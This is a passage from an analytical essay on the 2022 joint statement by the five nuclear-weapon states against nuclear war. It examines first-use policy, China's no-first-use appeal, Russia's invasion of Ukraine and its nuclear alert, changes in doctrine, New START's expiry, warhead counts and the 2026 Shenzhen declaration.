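SIPRI saw an "evident contradiction" when a state renounces nuclear war but keeps the option of striking first with nuclear weapons, as all of the five except China do. It did not set out the steps, but the argument seems to need four premises:

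1. A nuclear war must never be fought.
2. A state that uses nuclear weapons first in a conflict starts a nuclear war.
3. A state that reserves the right to do something accepts that it may do it.
4. A state cannot consistently hold that something must never happen and that it may bring it about.

If all four premises are true, a state that has signed the formula can't consistently keep the option of first use. The five leaders had affirmed the first premise, and the fourth is hard to deny. A signatory could dispute the second by arguing that a single limited strike is not a war, but that would be an awkward defence because the formula would then permit small nuclear attacks.

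Defenders of deterrence dispute the third premise. They say a state threatens first use to prevent war, including conventional war that might turn nuclear. If the threat works, nobody attacks and the state never has to carry it out. In their view, this is the result the state wants and the one the formula describes.

Ahmad, speaking for the British government, took roughly this position in the Lords within ten days of the statement's publication. When Lord West of Spithead asked whether nuclear weapons were the reason there had been no world war since 1945, Ahmad agreed that they had kept the peace in Europe. Lord Alton of Liverpool had earlier credited the five with saying that "there should be no first use". Ahmad neither accepted nor corrected this, and answered that all five regarded the weapons as "a defensive mechanism".

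Spencer-Churchill, in *Three things wrong with the pledge by nuclear powers*, also believed in deterrence but argued that the pledge weakened it by making nuclear stockpiles less effective at preventing conventional war. He was closer to SIPRI than to Ahmad in thinking that the pledge conflicted with the threat to use nuclear weapons. But he wanted to protect that threat, whereas SIPRI wanted governments to give it up.

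The deterrence reply faces the dilemma Gittings had posed, that the threat is either a bluff or serious. A government that is secretly bluffing can reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first without accepting that it may ever do so, which makes the third premise false for that government. A government that means its threat can be consistent only if it reads "must never be fought" as an aim that might fail, and plans for that failure, rather than as a rule about its own conduct.

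SIPRI's reading also has a difficulty. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack is fighting a nuclear war too, so an absolute rule would condemn China's policy along with the other four. Still, if all five states pledged no first use and kept the pledge, none of them would deliberately start a nuclear war, whereas a first-use policy allows a state to start one. This difference in risk is a good reason to prefer no first use, but it doesn't prove a contradiction. It also leaves open whether threats of first use prevent more wars than they turn into nuclear wars. The long peace that West and Ahmad cited can't settle that question, because nobody knows what would have happened without the threats.

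Several critics would have accepted less than no first use. Kimball suggested that governments could adopt a "sole purpose" policy, as Biden had promised in 2020, under which nuclear weapons exist only to deter a nuclear attack or perhaps to answer one. Steve Hucklesby, a policy adviser to the Methodist Church, called declaring either policy "a logical follow-on" in the Joint Public Issues Team's *We affirm that a nuclear war cannot be won* (2022). The British government had moved the other way in 2021, when it suggested that its nuclear weapons might one day deter an overwhelming cyber-attack. SIPRI cautioned that a sole-purpose policy might still allow first use, depending on how it was defined. America's allies in Europe and Asia were nevertheless urging Washington to adopt neither policy in its forthcoming nuclear review.

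### China's appeal

On 4 January Fu said that China hoped the other four states would also commit to no first use, according to CGTN's *China hopes P5 commits to mutual no first use of nuclear weapons* (2022). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of his briefing that day omits the appeal, mentioning only talks on "reducing the role of nuclear weapons in national security policies". But Fu repeated it in his longer interview with CGTN, calling no first use "one concrete step" towards ensuring that nobody used the weapons again. He found it illogical that Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, was "the most vocal opponent" of such a policy.

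The obvious objection was that China's own arsenal was growing. In November 2021 the US Defense Department had estimated that China might have 700 warheads by 2027 and possibly 1,000 by 2030, according to DW's *China* (2022). Fu denied any dramatic expansion. *Ministry dismisses claims of nuclear capabilities* (Zhao, 2022) quotes him as saying that China was modernising only for "reliability and safety reasons" and would happily join nuclear negotiations if Russia and the United States first cut their stockpiles to its level. But in the CGTN interview he spoke of China "expanding a little bit its nuclear capabilities", which he blamed on American missile defences and plans to station American missiles in Asia.

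A larger arsenal is compatible with no first use, because a state that intends only to retaliate needs enough weapons for some to survive an attack. China's arsenal would also have remained far smaller than the American and Russian military stockpiles, which the Federation of American Scientists, cited by Deen, put at around 4,000 warheads each. But outsiders can't verify a promise about when a state would use its weapons, so they have to judge it partly by the forces the state builds. Fu told CGTN that no first use affects the size of an arsenal and its level of alert, which gave other governments a reason to watch China's warhead numbers before following its example.

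## What the five states did afterwards

By December 2026 no two of the five states had gone to war with each other, so the leaders had kept their first promise as worded. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February 2026, but the promise covered only war "between Nuclear-Weapon States", and neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons.

Two other passages are harder to reconcile with the invasion of Ukraine. The leaders had called reducing strategic risks a foremost responsibility and said they intended to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation. Russia attacked while such diplomacy was under way. Bugos (2022) reports in *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert* that Biden had agreed in principle to meet Putin, and that the American and Russian foreign ministers were due to meet in Geneva on 24 February,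 the day the invasion began. Eight days earlier, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova had told reporters that Russia had "no intention of invading" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova, Moscow, February 16, 2022*, 2022).

The G7 is a group of rich democracies that includes Britain, France and the United States. Before the Review Conference of August 2022, its Non-Proliferation Directors Group welcomed the statement but wrote that Russia's talk of raising its nuclear alert "undermines the credibility of Russia's commitment" to it. The directors condemned the invasion of Ukraine separately, as a breach of international law, probably because the leaders had promised nothing about attacks on non-nuclear states. In 2026, a coalition of disarmament groups argued in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address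 the Disarmament Deficit* that the wars on Ukraine and Iran showed the need for legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

### Putin's threats and the alert of February 2022

As the invasion began, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences that you have never experienced in your history" (translation from CNN, 2022). He named no weapon in that sentence, but three days later he ordered Russia's deterrence forces, which include its nuclear weapons, onto a "special regime of combat duty", citing aggressive statements by the leaders of major NATO countries and unfriendly economic measures, meaning sanctions. Bugos reported that when Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, was asked about nuclear use, he replied "god forbid it" and called the order "a kind of deterrence".

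The leaders had affirmed that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression" but had not defined aggression. Putin was now applying the word very loosely, to sanctions and hostile speeches, although in Russia's own doctrine at the time, the term referred to aggression with weapons.

The order seems to have changed little in practice. Defence minister Sergei Shoigu told Putin on 28 February that the duty shifts commanding the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers had begun working with extra staff, according to Xinhua's *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert* (2022). A senior US defence official told reporters he had no reason to doubt the order but could not yet say what it had changed. There was no sign that the United States or NATO raised the alert level of their own forces in response. Putin's announcement was therefore mainly a signal, meant to make Western governments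 worry more about nuclear war and so discourage them from intervening. It is difficult to describe that as reducing strategic risk.

### New doctrines in Moscow and Washington

On 2 November 2022 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia's nuclear doctrine was purely defensive and "does not permit broad interpretation", in the translation in Meduza's *Russia ministry of foreign affairs issues statement on prevention of nuclear war* (2022). But AFP pointed out in The Moscow Times' *Russia says top priority is to avoid clash of nuclear powers* (2022) that Russia had repeatedly suggested the doctrine also protected the Ukrainian territory it claimed to have annexed.

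On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The threshold had been a threat to the state's survival, and is now a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The new version also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, a plain reference to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Putin had justified the revision that September by saying that new military threats to Russia and its allies had emerged. The new version still describes Russian policy as defensive. Both versions are compatible with the five leaders' sentence about defensive purposes, so that sentence restricts little.

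The United States moved in a similar direction in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that in August the Pentagon was planning to give tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes a larger role in its guidance on nuclear use. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises that did not threaten American survival. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the country's strategic forces, said the plan was "about deterrence first and foremost" and aimed to make adversaries less likely to consider using a nuclear weapon in a regional war. Officials also pointed to the growing regional nuclear forces of other states.

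The Arms Control Association asked whether Washington would come to rely on threats to start a nuclear war. That worry follows from Colby's reasoning, because a nuclear option tailored to a limited stake is of little use unless a president might really choose it. But the same review would reportedly give less weight to "damage limitation", which means destroying or intercepting an enemy's nuclear forces before they can land. Damage limitation comes closest to a plan for winning a nuclear war, and it has driven much of the past competition in arms. Colby said that with nuclear weapons on both sides, neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate". Compared with existing policy, the planned guidance would therefore be more consistent with the first half of the Reagan-Gorbachev formula, that a nuclear war "cannot be won", but less consistent with the second, that it "must never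 be fought".

China kept its no-first-use policy and restated it in a white paper in November 2025. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that the US Defense Department believes China is preparing to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after satellites and radars detect an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This would still be retaliation, since the other side would have fired first, but it leaves a leader only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could lead to the unintended use that the five had promised to guard against. Russia and the United States already have satellites and radars that can give such warning.

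### New START and nuclear testing

The leaders had stressed "preserving and complying with" their arms control agreements. Russia suspended New START in 2023, according to CND, the British disarmament campaign. The treaty then expired on 5 February 2026. Croucher (2026) observed in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that this left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century. The disarmament groups noted in their statement that Russia and the United States had not reached even an informal understanding to replace the treaty.

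New START's expiry broke no rule, because the treaty had reached the end of its agreed term. Russia's suspension departed more clearly from the leaders' statement, since a government that stops carrying out a treaty neither preserves nor complies with it. The United States shares responsibility for the lack of a successor treaty. One practical loss is the data the two countries declared under New START, which Kristensen and Korda used to draw on. They must now estimate both countries' deployed strategic forces without it.

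The dispute over testing concerns the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which the leaders' statement did not name. The treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine states have yet to ratify it. The United States last conducted a full-scale underground test in 1992. But in 2025 Trump told the Pentagon to start testing again "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, Croucher writes, and a senior State Department official has left open whether that could include a full-scale explosion. American officials accuse China of setting off a nuclear explosion with a force of ten tons in June 2020, and Russia of secret tests in the past.

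The event China is accused of predates the joint statement, so proof of it would damage trust in a different commitment rather than show that Beijing had broken a promise made in 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), all five states had agreed while negotiating the test ban that it allowed no nuclear yield. In May 2026 Britain, France and the United States proposed talks among the five on ways to detect even the smallest tests. In October the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", and several diplomats described the American presentation that followed as confrontational.

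### Arsenals

SIPRI publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals. The table compares its figures for the month the leaders issued their statement, from *World nuclear forces* (2022), with Kristensen and Korda's figures for four years later. Usable warheads are those in military stockpiles, including deployed warheads, which are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Usable, January 2022 | Usable, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2022 | Deployed, January 2026 |
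|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,708 | 3,700 | 1,744 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 4,477 | 4,400 | 1,588 | 1,796 |
| United Kingdom | 180 | 225 | 120 | 120 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 280 |
| China | 350 | 620 | None | 34 |

Some of these differences come from how SIPRI counts warheads. SIPRI revises its estimates as it learns more, and the increase it reported for 2023 suggests that within a year it had raised its figure for the world's usable warheads in January 2022 by about 50. It classed 45 British warheads as retired in 2022 but now counts them as usable, while Britain's total has stayed at 225. Part of the rise in deployed Russian warheads also reflects a reassessment, and the figure for China's deployed warheads is very uncertain.

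The growth of China's arsenal is too large to explain in this way. It rose by an estimated 77% in four years, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes it as growing faster than any other. In January 2022 Fu Cong denied that there was a dramatic expansion, disputing the Pentagon's forecast of up to 700 warheads by 2027. That forecast now looks about right. China can still say that it is far behind Russia and the United States.

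The other four have mostly announced increases that do not yet appear in the figures. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, before the joint statement, and in 2025 said it would buy 12 American aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs. In March 2026 Macron ordered an increase in France's warheads and said France would stop publishing their number. The United States and Russia could load more warheads onto missiles they already have.

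The leaders said they intended to prevent an arms race, but there is now some evidence of one, in which governments build weapons because their rivals do. Advocates of a larger American force cite China's new deployments, and in 2022 Fu blamed American missile defences for China's build-up. Weapons programmes were already under way when the leaders issued their statement, and in June 2022 SIPRI (2022) expected arsenals to grow over the following decade.

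### Talks among the five

The United States halted its strategic stability dialogue with Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion of Ukraine began, but the P5 process continued. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints announcements of working-level or expert meetings in Riyadh in February 2024, Geneva that July and Dubai that December. In Dubai, with China as chair, the five states discussed their nuclear doctrines and agreed that this helped to avoid misunderstanding. Britain took over as chair in September 2025 and held two meetings by the end of the year.

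France, the next chair, proposed a more ambitious agenda in April 2026. Its foreign minister wanted the five to discuss reducing risk, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, the test ban treaty and a future "security framework". Officials held an unannounced meeting in New York in the week of 5 October. Anonymous diplomats told the Arms Control Association about it. When the association published its account, none of the five governments had described the meeting's content or outcome.

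The leaders had resolved to pursue "constructive dialogue", and in this modest sense they did. Russian and Western officials kept discussing nuclear doctrine while the West was arming Ukraine against Russia, which has some value. But the process had begun 12 years before the statement, so the statement may have played no part in its survival. The process has also remained among officials, and the disarmament groups pointed out in 2026 that the five were not negotiating disarmament with one another in any forum.

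The two Review Conferences held since the statement both ended without an agreed outcome. The five states had timed their statement to improve the mood at the first, in August 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had spoiled it long before the conference opened. Russia alone blocked the final document, objecting to passages on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied. The second conference closed on 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to fail, counting the one in 2015.

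### Russia's reaffirmation and the absence of nuclear use

On 2 November 2022 the Russian foreign ministry declared, in the version carried by TASS, that "we fully reaffirm our commitment" to the joint statement. It said the most urgent task was to avoid any military clash between nuclear powers, and called on the other four states to join in that task and to stop infringing on each other's vital interests.

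A government at war can use the first promise to its own advantage. Because the promise covers only war among the five, Russia could invade Ukraine without breaking it and then remind Western governments of their duty to stay out. Within months, the G7 directors and the Russian ministry were quoting the statement against each other. Both could do so honestly enough, since the directors relied on its commitment to reducing risk and the ministry on its commitment to avoiding a clash.

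The declaration was part of a collective softening of nuclear rhetoric by senior Russian officials in early November, which the Institute for the Study of War in Washington describes in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* (2022). On 27 October Putin had said that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia's delegation to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe repeated both the assurance and the formula on 7 November, in a text that the organization circulated (OSCE, 2022).

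If the joint statement ever restrained anyone, it may well have done so in these weeks. But the order of events fits equally well with Putin deciding to lower the tension for other reasons and the ministry then using the statement because it suited his decision.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the leaders issued their statement, but none had done so in the 76 years before it either. Fear of retaliation, doubts about what a nuclear strike would achieve on the battlefield, and the likely anger of China and India could each explain Russia's restraint. Governments also tend to sign declarations that match what they already intend to do, so even full compliance would be weak evidence that the statement influenced them. To credit the statement, a historian would need evidence that a leader seriously considered using a nuclear weapon and decided against it partly because of the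 promise. Such records usually stay secret for decades.

### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, called the three-way meeting unprecedented. Xinhua published the leaders' declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It has four numbered points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirm the Reagan-Gorbachev formula and announce that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation.

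The three leaders left out nearly everything else in the 2022 statement, including any mention of the NPT, disarmament, an arms race, de-targeting or accidental use. They also dropped the sentence on defensive purposes, which had done the most to make the formula acceptable to governments relying on deterrence. The new text is firmer in one respect, because the five leaders of 2022 never wrote that they "will" do anything. But Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, noted that the three set no deadline or format for the dialogue and did not commit to a treaty.

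Neither Britain nor France belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, so their absence does not necessarily mean that anyone refused to include them. Still, three of the five states have now repeated the formula without the two that were slowest to accept it. The American signature is a bigger change because, by Russian and Chinese accounts, Trump's first administration had not wanted to endorse the formula at all. His second administration endorsed it while planning for limited nuclear strikes and threatening to resume nuclear tests.

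Croucher, writing in Newsweek on the day of the summit, thought the declaration probably belonged "in the trash". He objected that it named none of the wars under way, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev had mentioned Afghanistan and the Iran-Iraq War in their 1987 summit statement. He noted that the invasion of Ukraine had come soon after the 2022 statement, and thought the three leaders seemed to be pushing the world closer to the war they had renounced. He also wrote that the promised dialogue "is not a negotiation".

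The UN responded more favourably. Its deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, said that it "definitely" welcomed the reaffirmation that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should start one, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *ООН приветствовала заявление Путина, Трампа и Си о недопустимости ядерной войны* (2026). This does not really contradict Croucher, who was judging the whole document against what its signatories were doing, while Haq was welcoming one sentence. Croucher's complaint about the dialogue may also prove premature, although the three leaders, unlike Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, had no joint arms negotiation under way.
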